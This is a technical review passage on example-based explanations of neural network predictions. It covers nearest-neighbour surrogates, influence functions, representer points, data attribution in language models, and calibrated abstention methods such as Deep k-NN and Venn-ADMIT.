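If K examples have equal weight, the perplexity is K, so it would be 5,400 for the T-shirt. For three examples with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, it is 2.3. KernelICL, a method by Miftachov and colleagues, applies a weighted average to tabular foundation models, which read a whole labelled table together with a new row and predict the missing label without retraining. Making the weights fall faster with distance lowers the perplexity but may reduce accuracy. They report that KernelICL performs on par with existing tabular foundation models on 55 data sets.

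However, KernelICL also uses the training labels to compute the representations, so correcting one label can change all the weights as well as that example's own contribution. The weighted average exactly equals the model's prediction for the current table, but a reader cannot use it to calculate how correcting a label would change that prediction.

The same length problem occurs outside deep learning. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) studies random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree places the input in a group of training examples and averages their labels, so the forest's output is also an exact weighted sum of labels. On a yes-or-no task about chemical compounds, a forest of 100 trees used an average of 566 training examples per prediction. With 1,500 trees, it used about 2,050, more than half of the training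 set, and accuracy rose only from 78.9% to 79.1%.

Boström addresses this by predicting from only the examples with the largest weights, after rescaling those weights to add up to one. He found that this could greatly shorten the explanations without reducing accuracy, and sometimes improved it. The short list is then an exact explanation, because the prediction is computed from those examples alone. A DWAC could similarly predict from only the ten nearest examples. This would change about 2% of its predictions on Fashion MNIST and 23% on Covertype. Card and colleagues do not report whether the changed predictions would be better or worse.

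Showing readers fewer neighbours than the K-NN uses can mislead them. In one ToxiGen case, the input was a statement that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The nearest training statement made almost the same point and was labelled "harmful", but the K-NN predicted "benign" because other neighbours outvoted it. A reader who saw only the nearest statement would have expected "harmful", which was the correct label. Five short statements are easy enough to show in full, but Su and colleagues point out that even one example might be too much to read if the examples are scientific papers.

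A fixed support set also limits how many examples an auditor has to examine. Wang and Sabuncu's bird classifier can make all its predictions from 200 photographs, one per species, with an error rate less than a percentage point higher than with the full training set. An auditor could look through all 200 in an afternoon. But each photograph is chosen to be typical of its species, so it may have little in common with the bird being classified.

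A short list can also be somewhat arbitrary. If thousands of T-shirts are almost equally close to the input, tiny differences in distance determine which ten the reader sees. Another ten would have produced the same label, and a network trained from a different random start might well have selected them.

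## Whether the neighbours caused the prediction

The eight similar sentences shown beside a prediction caused the surrogate's prediction, but they may not have influenced the original network's. A reader may well conclude that they did. The direct way to test this is to remove those sentences from the training data, retrain the network and see whether its prediction changes.

### How similarity and influence come apart

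A close neighbour may have almost no influence by itself, and the simplest reason is that the training data contains near-duplicates of it, such as twenty sentences in which different learners make the same mistake. Together the twenty sentences may still have a large influence, so the network may have learned from a neighbour even if removing it alone doesn't change the prediction.

A distant example can also have a large influence if it moves the decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that get different predictions. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and puts the boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes. Class A has training examples at 0, 2 and 4, and class B has them at 7, 8 and 15. The averages are 2 and 10, so the boundary is at 6, and the classifier assigns a new input at 5 to class A.

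| Example removed | Distance from the input | Boundary after refitting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | A |
| 4 (class A) | 1 | 5.5 | A |
| 15 (class B) | 10 | 4.75 | B |

Removing the nearest example doesn't change the prediction, but removing the farthest one does. The farthest example doesn't have the predicted label and would come last in a list of nearest neighbours.

This can happen even more easily with deep networks, because the training examples also shape the representation in which the program measures distance. A grammar network may have learned to recognise a wrong plural from hundreds of sentences containing other nouns, none of which would appear among the neighbours of "informations".

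### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested directly whether the neighbours caused the prediction, using 500 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each test image, they found the nearest training images at the network's last layer, removed them from the training set and retrained the network from scratch. They then compared the prediction and loss on each test image before and after retraining.

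| Neighbours removed | MNIST, predictions changed | CIFAR-10, predictions changed | CIFAR-10, average change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | −0.41 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | −0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | −0.34 |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | −0.53 |

Yadav and Chaudhuri expected larger removals to have larger effects and found no such trend. They suggest that the remaining images contain enough information, unless the test image is noisy or unusual. This fits MNIST well, because it has about 6,000 training images of each digit and removing 20 leaves plenty of others. At most five of the 500 MNIST predictions changed.

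Removing a single photograph out of 50,000 is unlikely to explain why a fifth of the predictions changed on CIFAR-10. If it did, removing 20 should change many more. A more likely explanation is that retraining changes some predictions by itself. Networks usually start from random parameters and see the training data in a random order, so two networks trained on identical data will disagree on some images. Separating this effect from that of the neighbours would require retraining with nothing removed, or with the same number of random images removed. Yadav and Chaudhuri report neither control. More recently, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) included a random control, comparing targeted removals from the training data of GPT-2, a small language model, with random ones.

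The losses support the same conclusion. If the neighbours had been helping the network reach the right answer, removing them should have raised the loss. On CIFAR-10, the average loss fell for every number of neighbours removed, and the loss fell on about 70% of individual images. Perhaps the retrained networks were slightly better or less overconfident than the original for some unrelated reason. On MNIST, the average loss rose by 0.009 to 0.034, but the change varied so much between images that none of these averages is clearly different from zero.

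The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that MNIST predictions rarely depend on their 20 nearest neighbours, but it doesn't settle the question for CIFAR-10. Su and colleagues didn't retrain the network after their deletions, so their results don't help here.

### Influence functions

Retraining a network for every prediction is usually far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result instead. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes them as an approximation to an infinitesimal version of the experiment. One imagines giving a training example slightly less weight, calculates how the fitted parameters would shift, and works out what this would do to the loss on a test example. For training example i and test example t, the estimated rise in the test loss after removing i is:

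influence ≈ (1/n) · gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here n is the number of training examples, and gᵢ and gₜ are the gradients, with respect to the parameters, of the loss on the two examples. If the gradients point in similar directions, adjusting the network to fit one example also helps it fit the other. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Dividing by it gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss much on the rest of the training set.

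Yadav and Chaudhuri repeated their experiment, removing the most influential images instead of the nearest ones. This changed 19% to 23% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST, much like removing the neighbours. However, they used only 100 test images, froze every layer except the last, and looked for influential images in a subsample of 1,000 training images. They think the subsampling may explain why the two methods gave similar results, and they call for further investigation.

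This caveat is serious. A random subsample of a thousand images is 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so it would contain the most influential image for a given prediction only one time in fifty. Most of the randomly removed images were probably not very influential, yet removing them changed about as many predictions as removing the neighbours did. This also suggests that the changes had little to do with which images were missing.

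Influence functions are also an imperfect substitute for retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian term and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. A low influence score is therefore some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that a neighbour didn't contribute to the prediction.

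### Representer points

A network's output can sometimes be written exactly as a weighted sum over its training examples, and the weights can be very different from those that a K-NN would use. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived this result for networks whose output layer is linear. Let fᵢ be the features of training example i, meaning its representation just before the output layer, and let Θ be the output layer's weights. The scores for a test example are then Θfₜ. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation:

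(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖Θ‖²

At a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce this total, its gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂Φᵢ) fᵢᵀ + 2λΘ = 0

Φᵢ stands for the network's scores on example i. Solving for Θ shows that the weights are themselves a sum over the training examples, and multiplying by fₜ gives the scores for the test example:

Φₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂Φᵢ

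Each training example contributes αᵢ times its similarity to the test example, measured by the dot product of their features. Yeh and colleagues call this contribution the representer value. A positive value raises the score for a class and a negative one lowers it.

For an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, the αᵢ for an example's own class is proportional to 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An example that the network already fits almost perfectly therefore has an αᵢ close to zero. The following numbers are invented:

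| Training example | Similarity to the input | Probability of its own label | 1 − p | Similarity × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 100 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Less similar | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16 |

The less similar example contributes 160 times as much to the score. But a K-NN would rank the more similar example first, and a reader would take it to be the main reason for the prediction.

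The very similar example may still have influenced the prediction. Removing it and refitting only the output layer would hardly change the weights, because they already nearly satisfy the stationary condition without it. But the earlier layers also trained on that example, and it may have helped create the features that now make it so easy to classify.

A similar problem arises in language models, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They compare the cross-entropy gradient with the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]:

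cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient

When the model predicts a word with near certainty, the factor 1 − p makes the cross-entropy gradient almost zero, even if that word states the fact whose origin a researcher wants to trace. A small gradient at the end of training may mean either that an example was irrelevant or that the network has learned it thoroughly.

The result also requires that the penalty be present and that training reach a stationary point with high precision, which most trained networks have not done. Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the output layer of an existing network with the penalty, using the network's own probabilities as targets. On CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the refitted layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones. Calculating the values for a test image then took 0.1 seconds on average, compared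 with 267 seconds for influence functions. However, αᵢ now depends on how far the refitted layer is from the original network's probabilities, rather than on how far the network is from the true label. The features also stay fixed throughout. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, representer points depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions can account for the whole model.

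Yeh and colleagues used the values to examine the errors of a network that recognises animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among those that counted most strongly against "antelope". These four photographs showed antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. A search for training photographs with the predicted label, "deer", would have missed them.

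Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) describe a problem in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* that may also explain why the same four photographs came up every time. For four different CIFAR-10 test images with the same predicted class, the method returned the same three training images in the same order. The values of αᵢ vary so much between training examples that they outweigh the small differences between test images of one class, so the result explains the class more than the individual prediction. Sui and colleagues also object that the method explains the refitted network instead of the original. When they changed the strength of the penalty, the top training images for a single test image changed too.

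Their own version leaves out the penalty and approximates the original output layer with a single step from a nearby set of weights. The resulting formula includes the inverse Hessian and closely resembles an influence function. The method returned different training images for different test images, and changing its settings hardly affected which images it returned. In tests on finding deliberately mislabelled training data, it was at most 3% better than the earlier methods, so its main advantage is that its explanations are specific to each case.

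### Similarity of gradients

An alternative to feature similarity is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to all of its parameters, in every layer. If the kernel value is large, a small parameter change that raises the output for one input would also raise it for the other. This is much closer than feature similarity to how training on one example affects the prediction for another.

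Engel and colleagues built most of their surrogates on approximations to this kernel. In theory, a network trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a weighted sum over its training examples, with a kernel accumulated over every step of training. Engel and colleagues compute the kernel only once, after training, and fit the weights separately, so their surrogates only approximate the network. Across eight combinations of network and data set, Kendall's tau between the surrogate's and the network's rankings of test examples ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tau was 0.78, compared with 0.63 for a surrogate that used only final-layer features.

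These figures measure fidelity, and a faithful sum over training examples does not necessarily predict what would happen after retraining. The cause of a prediction is rarely known, but in their experiment with yellow squares, Engel and colleagues planted it themselves. The network could only have learned to connect the square with the false label from the altered training photographs. For each test photograph, the researchers retrieved the five most similar training photographs and raised an alarm if at least three had the square.

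All the gradient-based measures were almost perfect, with precision and recall of at least 99.9%. So was a measure that added up the similarities at several layers, with a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 100%. The final layer alone was close to useless for this purpose. Its published precision of 1.65% and recall of 50.61% are impossible together with equal numbers of clean and altered test photographs, because they would require more false alarms than there are clean photographs. The two numbers may have been swapped, in which case the final layer caught fewer than 2% of the altered photographs.

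Yadav and Chaudhuri had recommended the last layer because its nearest neighbours agreed best with the network's predictions. The layer whose neighbours best match the predictions may therefore be a poor choice for finding their cause. But the measure that used several layers succeeded, so similarity between representations can sometimes be used to find the cause, at least when it is as conspicuous as a yellow square.

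### Explanations that look right

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, 2020) set three minimum requirements for a similarity measure. First, its ranking of the training examples should change when a randomly initialised network replaces the trained one, since otherwise the ranking does not depend on the network. Second, the top-ranked example should belong to the predicted class. Third, it should belong to the same subclass as the input. To test the third requirement, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a network to tell these apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input.

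| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance at the last layer | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine similarity at the last layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

These are averages over several data sets and networks. The last layer was good at finding examples of the right class but no better than the raw inputs at finding the right subclass. But it passed the test with the random network, which the raw inputs fail by definition.

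Influence functions performed poorly because they multiply gradients without correcting for their length. A few training examples had extremely large gradients and ranked first for many different inputs, whatever their class. Hanawa and colleagues therefore recommend the cosine similarity of gradients. Part of this measure's near-perfect score on the class test follows from its definition. For a linear classifier, it equals the cosine similarity of the inputs multiplied by that of the prediction errors, and the second factor cannot be negative when two examples have the same label.

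The class and subclass tests measure whether an explanation would seem sensible to a user, not whether it is causally right. In the example with the boundary at 6, the training example that decided the prediction belonged to the opposite class, so a method that correctly picked it out would fail the class test. The low scores of influence functions therefore don't show that they misjudge influence, and a score of 88% doesn't show that the nearest neighbours at the last layer influenced the predictions.

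### Comparisons in language models

Recent experiments on language models also found that ranking training documents by similarity and by influence gives different results. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training documents. They used seven base models with up to eight billion parameters and fine-tuned them on five data sets. Some methods compared gradients, while others compared the model's internal representations, the outputs of separate text-embedding models, or the words that documents share.

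Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with those based on text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between methods of different kinds, accuracy never exceeded 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, except between text embeddings and shared words. They conclude that methods of one kind are not reliable substitutes for methods of another.

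They did not retrain any models with documents removed, so the comparison doesn't show which of the disagreeing methods is right. Among the gradient methods, influence functions and simpler gradient comparisons also ranked the full set of documents very differently, although they often agreed on which of two documents mattered more.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions and sorting rules, so that only those documents could have taught the model the answers. They therefore knew which documents each method should rank highest. For each fact, they counted how many of its N documents were among the N that each method ranked highest. Similarity between final-layer representations did poorly throughout.

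The gradient methods were also unreliable. In the task with made-up functions, one of them, TRAK, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. Another, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Repetition therefore makes causes harder to trace, even for methods designed to estimate influence. A simple search for shared words did well, mainly because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

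The gradient methods did poorly largely because the gradients of well-learned words vanish and because the methods averaged over whole documents. Switching to negative log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring words helped them find 35 to 72 percentage points more of the documents, depending on the method. Yu and colleagues then checked their changes on a separate set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 46% with the improved EK-FAC and by 30% with the standard one. This test covered three gradient methods and word search but not representation similarity, so the evidence against representation similarity comes only from the invented facts. That evidence also concerns whole documents, each represented at its last token, whereas Schmaltz compares individual words in a layer trained for the task, which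 might do better.

Representations can predict the effects of retraining if researchers train them to do so. *AirRep*, the method in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), learns a representation specifically for attribution. It predicted how models behave after retraining on different subsets of the data better than a gradient-based method did, and used about one eightieth of the computation per query. However, a representation trained this way no longer shows which cases the original network treats as similar.

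### The case for matching without a causal claim

Someone can accept all of this evidence and still defend nearest-neighbour explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) summarises this position as "Similarity not causation". Its retrieval method returns the training data that the model represents most like its output. The paper explicitly does not claim that this data influenced the output, since such a claim would require estimating the results of retraining. It argues that the similarity scores are meaningful by construction if they come from the same encoder that feeds into the prediction.

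This is a good reply for many kinds of audit. When the grammar network missed the wrong "are" in the learner's sentence, the closest match was a correct "are" in a similar position. A teacher can see from this that the network represents the two uses similarly, and can look for other sentences where it might make the same mistake. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the matching sentence affected the network's training, or even whether it was in the training set.

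Matches can also reveal groupings nobody would have thought to look for. Schoenegger and Roth found that some methods put refusals of unsafe requests next to questions about a model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated. An auditor might want to know that a model treats these alike. But one of the methods that tended to do this used a separate embedding model, so the groupings may come partly from the wording of the texts.

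The phrase "by construction" is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because an encoder can feed into the prediction while much of what it computes has no effect on the output. In Schmaltz's grammar network, for example, the representations of two words can be far apart only because of numbers that max-pooling discards.

More importantly, the reply gives up the claim that the neighbours caused the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues describe the typical explanation of this kind as saying that the model classifies an image as a cat because similar training images were also cats. Matching supports only the weaker claim that the model represents the image much like certain images labelled as cats. If one of those labels is wrong, it may be worth correcting, but there is no particular reason to expect retraining with the corrected label to change the network's prediction.

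The difference matters most when someone wants to assign credit or blame. Suppose a newspaper finds that its article is the closest match for a language model's answer and asks for payment. The match shows that the model represents the article and the answer similarly, but the model could have learned the answer from another newspaper that reported the same fact.

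## Detecting unreliable predictions from distance and agreement

Neighbours can help identify an unreliable prediction even if they had no influence on it. If the closest training examples are far from the input, or their labels conflict, the training data offer little support for the prediction. A program can then abstain from predicting and, for example, pass the case to a person.

The program can abstain based on the distance to the nearest stored example, the agreement among the closest examples, or the size of the K-NN's output. Almost any useful signal will raise accuracy if the program rejects enough cases, so the results mean little without the coverage, the share of inputs that still receive a prediction.

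### Agreement at every layer

For each new image, the method in Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) finds the 75 training images with the closest representations at each layer and collects their labels. For each possible label j, it then counts the neighbours that disagree:

nonconformity(j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

Suppose a network has four layers, which gives 300 neighbours. If 280 of them have the label "3", 15 have the label "8" and 5 have other labels, the nonconformity is 20 for "3" and 285 for "8".

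To judge whether 20 is a lot, the method uses a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not train on. It computes the nonconformity of each calibration image's true label. Then, for each candidate label, it finds the share of these counts that are at least as high as the new image's count for that label. If 300 of 750 calibration images have a count of 20 or more, "3" gets a value of 0.40. If only three have a count of 285 or more, "8" gets 0.004. The method predicts the label with the highest value, here "3", and this value is the prediction's credibility. Papernot and McDaniel define confidence as one minus the second-highest value, which is 0.996 if no other digit does better than "8". So no other digit is plausible, but 60% of the calibration images had stronger support for their true labels.

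This calculation comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with held-out labelled cases. It makes thresholds easy to interpret. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, a user who rejects those with a credibility below 0.1 will reject at most about 10% of them.

Using the neighbours' labels instead of the network's output hardly changed accuracy. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel then gave the MNIST and SVHN networks images unlike their training data and compared the average credibility with the average softmax probability of the predicted class.

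| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Credibility | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is much lower than softmax probability in every row, but the two measures are on different scales. Softmax probabilities on ordinary test images were almost always above 80%, so an average of 33% is also a clear warning. Credibility varies widely even on ordinary images. A fairer test than comparing averages would set both thresholds to reject the same share of ordinary images, then count how many unfamiliar images each one rejects.

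Papernot and McDaniel also tested adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The table gives accuracy under three standard attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, network → neighbours | House numbers, network → neighbours | Traffic signs, network → neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
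| Basic Iterative Method | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The neighbours help because a small alteration changes the early layers less than the late ones. An altered "3" may end up among the 8s at the last layer while most of its neighbours at the first layer are still 3s. Accuracy is still poor under the first two attacks, but most of the wrong predictions have low credibility, so a program could reject many of them.

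However, these attacks targeted the ordinary network, and an attacker who knows about the neighbour search can try to fool that too. Papernot and McDaniel simulated this by altering each image to move its first-layer representation towards that of a similar image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of house numbers. They argue that the successful images had become ambiguous to people or now showed the new digit, in which case the changed prediction is hardly a mistake. Their grid of examples is suggestive, but it does not show how many of the successful house-number images a person would also have relabelled. The attack also targeted only one layer, so one that targeted the neighbours in all layers at once might succeed more often.

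### Limits on distance and output size

Schmaltz uses distance and output size to decide when his 2021 grammar surrogates should abstain. Both are necessary in principle, because a limit on distance catches words that are far from everything in the support set but still score high, and a minimum output size catches words whose neighbours disagree.

The limits are based on the average distance and average output of held-out words for which the surrogate and the network gave the same answer, calculated separately for flagged and unflagged words. Setting them requires no word labels. For the surrogate of the network with word labels, a flagged word must be within 38.9 of its nearest match and have an output of at least 1.3. An unflagged word must be within 25.3 and have an output of −1.6 or lower.

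The distance rule also requires the surrogate's prediction to match the label of the sentence that the nearest word came from. An unflagged word therefore passes only if its nearest match comes from a sentence with no errors. This condition is hard for correct words to meet because most learners' sentences contain an error, and it probably explains much of the low coverage below.

These results are for the combined test set of learners' sentences and news, with only learners' sentences in the support set. Each cell shows the F0.5, with coverage in brackets.

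| Surrogate for | No limits | Output limit | Distance limit | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 26.3 (100%) | 46.5 (44%) | 42.6 (9%) | 67.4 (5%) |
| Network with constraint | 27.0 (100%) | 45.9 (41%) | 53.5 (9%) | 75.8 (5%) |
| Network with word labels | 42.5 (100%) | 62.5 (58%) | 67.5 (9%) | 86.9 (5%) |

With both limits, the best surrogate reaches an F0.5 of 86.9, but it gives a prediction for only 4,219 of 92,597 words. The score covers only those words, so missed errors among the other 95% do not lower it. A teacher using the surrogate would get a short list of reliable judgements but would still have to check nearly the whole text.

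The output limit gives a better trade-off between coverage and F0.5. A filter that removed all the news text and nothing else would keep 45% of the words and give the F0.5 for learners' sentences alone, which was 47.0, 48.1 and 57.7 for the three surrogates. The output limit does about as well at similar coverage, coming close to the first two scores and exceeding the third. The two limits together do far better than the filter, so they must also be rejecting many of the difficult words in learners' sentences.

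An output limit does not require neighbours, because the network produces its own score. When Schmaltz sorted the words into five groups by output size, the surrogate's output tracked reliability at least as well as the network's did. A reader can also trace the surrogate's output to labelled examples, but the network alone may provide most of the gain from the output limit. To measure how much the distance limit adds, one would have to raise the minimum network score until only 5% of words remained and compare the F0.5 scores.

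### Film reviews and tweets

For whole documents, Schmaltz applies the same two limits to individual words and counts how many pass. He accepts the network's prediction for a film review only if at least about 10% of the review's words pass. He chose this figure so that every accepted prediction on 245 development reviews was correct. An optional second rule requires between 5 and 15 passing words, the typical range for correct predictions.

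He tested both rules on ordinary reviews, on reviews that paid workers had edited slightly to reverse their sentiment, and on Twitter messages. The network had trained only on ordinary reviews.

| Test data | All predictions | 10% rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 92.8% of 488 | 96.2% of 78 | 93.0% of 43 |
| Revised reviews | 88.7% of 488 | 98.1% of 52 | 97.0% of 33 |
| Tweets | 77.8% of 4,750 | 81.4% of 576 | 100% of 1 |

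On ordinary reviews, three of the 78 accepted predictions are wrong. Choosing 78 reviews at random would give five or six errors on average, and three or fewer about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the rule works. The revised reviews provide stronger evidence, since only one accepted prediction is wrong and random choice would give about six errors. Schmaltz reports that the error on revised reviews and one of the three on ordinary reviews involve wrong or ambiguous labels.

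The second rule does not help on the reviews, where it rejects 35 more ordinary reviews and 19 more revised ones, all of which the network had classified correctly. It is meant to catch unfamiliar text, and it rejects all but one of the tweets because, on average, only about one word per tweet passes the limits. Schmaltz considers this desirable, since tweets are very unlike the training data. That is reasonable for a cautious system, but the 10% rule alone fails on tweets. Although it allowed no mistakes on the development reviews, the network misclassified about 107 of the 576 tweets the rule accepts.

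### Counting consecutive matches

Schmaltz and Rasooly add a third signal, q, which counts neighbours in order, starting from the nearest training example. A neighbour counts if the network's prediction for it was correct and matches the surrogate's prediction for the new input. The count stops at the first neighbour that fails either condition.

In this invented example, the surrogate predicts that an amino acid belongs to a helix.

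| Neighbour | Network's prediction | True label | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helix | Helix | 1 |
| 2 | Helix | Helix | 2 |
| 3 | Helix | Strand | Stop |
| 4 | Helix | Helix | Not counted |

Here q is 2, whereas a simple count of matches would give 3. Order matters because q is zero if the first neighbour doesn't match, even if all the others do. If the network fits its training data almost perfectly, nearly every neighbour has a correct prediction, so the second condition rules out very few of them.

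With 25 neighbours, q runs from 0 to 25. On the validation data for protein structure, it separates good predictions from bad ones very well:

| q | Share of amino acids | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 57% |
| 1 to 24 | 54% | about 75% |
| 25 | 24% | 96% |

The middle figure follows from the other two and the overall accuracy of 76%.

Distance also matters, but less once q is known. Schmaltz and Rasooly divide the amino acids into those closer to the training data and those farther away. Accuracy is 82% in the closer group and 70% in the farther one. Part of this gap arises because q reaches 25 for about 35% of the closer group but only 16% of the farther one. When q is 25, accuracy is 96% in the closer group and 94% in the farther one. At this q, accuracy for true strands drops from 96% to 90%, while for helices it stays at 98%.

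### From groups to calibrated decisions

A user would usually prefer a rule such as "answer only when at least 90% of comparable predictions were correct" to a list of thresholds on q and distance. Venn-ADMIT, the method that Schmaltz and Rasooly propose, implements such a rule. It uses two calibration sets of labelled examples that neither the network nor the surrogate has trained on, and it handles each new input in four steps:

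1. Form a group from the calibration examples that have the same q as the input and a similar distance to their nearest training example. "Similar" means within one standard deviation of such distances.
2. Look for rival labels. For each label, take the examples in the group that truly have it, and find the probability that the surrogate gives to that label in at least 90% of them. A label remains possible if the surrogate's probability for it on the new input is above this value. The predicted label always remains. If any other label remains too, abstain.
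3. In the second calibration set, find the examples in the same group that have the same predicted label and also passed step 2. Work out what share of these predictions were correct, counting the new input as one of them. Its true label is unknown, so do this once as if the prediction were right and once as if it were wrong.
4. Give the prediction only if the lower of the two shares is at least 90%.

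The first two steps are a conformal method, and the last two use a Venn predictor, which gives more than one probability for the same event. Suppose 950 of 1,000 comparable predictions were correct. Counting the new prediction first as correct and then as incorrect gives shares of 951/1,001 and 950/1,001, both about 95%, so the program gives its prediction. If 9 of 10 were correct, the shares are 10/11 and 9/11, or 91% and 82%, and the program abstains. The new input changes the shares more in a small group, so the program is more likely to abstain when it has little data. It also abstains if any label has fewer than 1,000 calibration examples in the group, or fewer than 100 in the grammar task.

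Two optional safeguards make the program abstain more often. The first makes it abstain whenever q is below 25. The second counts the new input more than once in step 3 if its representation is unlike those of its group. If the input counted 60 times, the lower share in the first example would be 950/1,060, or 89.6%, and the program would abstain.

### What the guarantee assumes

Schmaltz and Rasooly state that the accepted predictions will be at least 90% accurate if the calibration examples and new inputs within each group are independent draws from the same distribution. The proportions of the groups can change. If a new collection of proteins has twice as many cases with q at 0, the program abstains more often. But inputs with q at 25 have to be as predictable in the new collection as in the old one, and nobody can verify this without labels from the new collection. Independence is also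 doubtful for words in the same sentence or amino acids in the same chain.

The guarantee is slightly too strong even when these assumptions hold. It rests on a theorem that one of the two probabilities from a Venn predictor is perfectly calibrated, but the theorem does not cover cases selected because the lower probability passed a threshold. Suppose the true accuracy in a group is 89%. With 1,000 comparable calibration examples, the observed accuracy will pass the 90% threshold by chance about one time in seven. The program will then accept predictions from this group, though only 89% of them will be correct. The shortfall is negligible with large groups but could be a few points with groups of 100.

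The guarantee also concerns averages over predictions of a given label. At least 90% of "error" predictions are guaranteed to be right, but the program may recognise fewer than 90% of the actual errors for which it gives an answer. Schmaltz and Rasooly also want this second kind of accuracy, and they report it in their experiments.

### Results for Venn-ADMIT

These results use the safeguard that gives extra weight to unusual inputs. Also requiring q to be 25 changes none of the figures in the table, because nearly all the accepted predictions already have that value.

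| Test data | Accuracy on everything | Accuracy when it answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, first test set | 77% | 96% | 24% |
| Protein structure, second test set | 71% | 93% | 16% |
| Film reviews | 93% | 94% | 76% |
| Tweets | 79% | 95% | 29% |
| Grammar, learners' sentences and news | 93% | 99% | 5% |

The method does much better on tweets than the 2021 rules, which reached only 81.4% at 12% coverage from a similar starting accuracy. On film reviews, where the surrogate already exceeded the 90% target, the method rejects a quarter of the reviews and gains only about one percentage point.

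The 93% in the grammar row is no better than flagging nothing, because about 93% of the words are correct. Accuracy on actual errors is more informative. Without either safeguard, Venn-ADMIT was 98% accurate over all the words for which it gave an answer, but it correctly flagged only 75% of the errors among them. Requiring q to be 25 raised the 75% to 89%, and adding the extra weight for unusual inputs raised it to 92%. The basic method had no guarantee on the news text, which violates the assumption that new inputs resemble the calibration data. Even the 92% is of limited practical use, because the errors it covers make up less than 1% of all the words in the test.

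Schmaltz and Rasooly compare their method with several conformal predictors, which return a set of labels that should contain the true one at least 90% of the time. That rate is an average, so sets with a single label can be right much less often. If half the inputs get a set of every possible label, which is always right, the other half can be wrong 20% of the time and the average will still be 90%. On the grammar test, a standard method called RAPS gave a single label for 83% of words. It was 94% accurate on those words but recognised only 34% of the grammatical errors among them.

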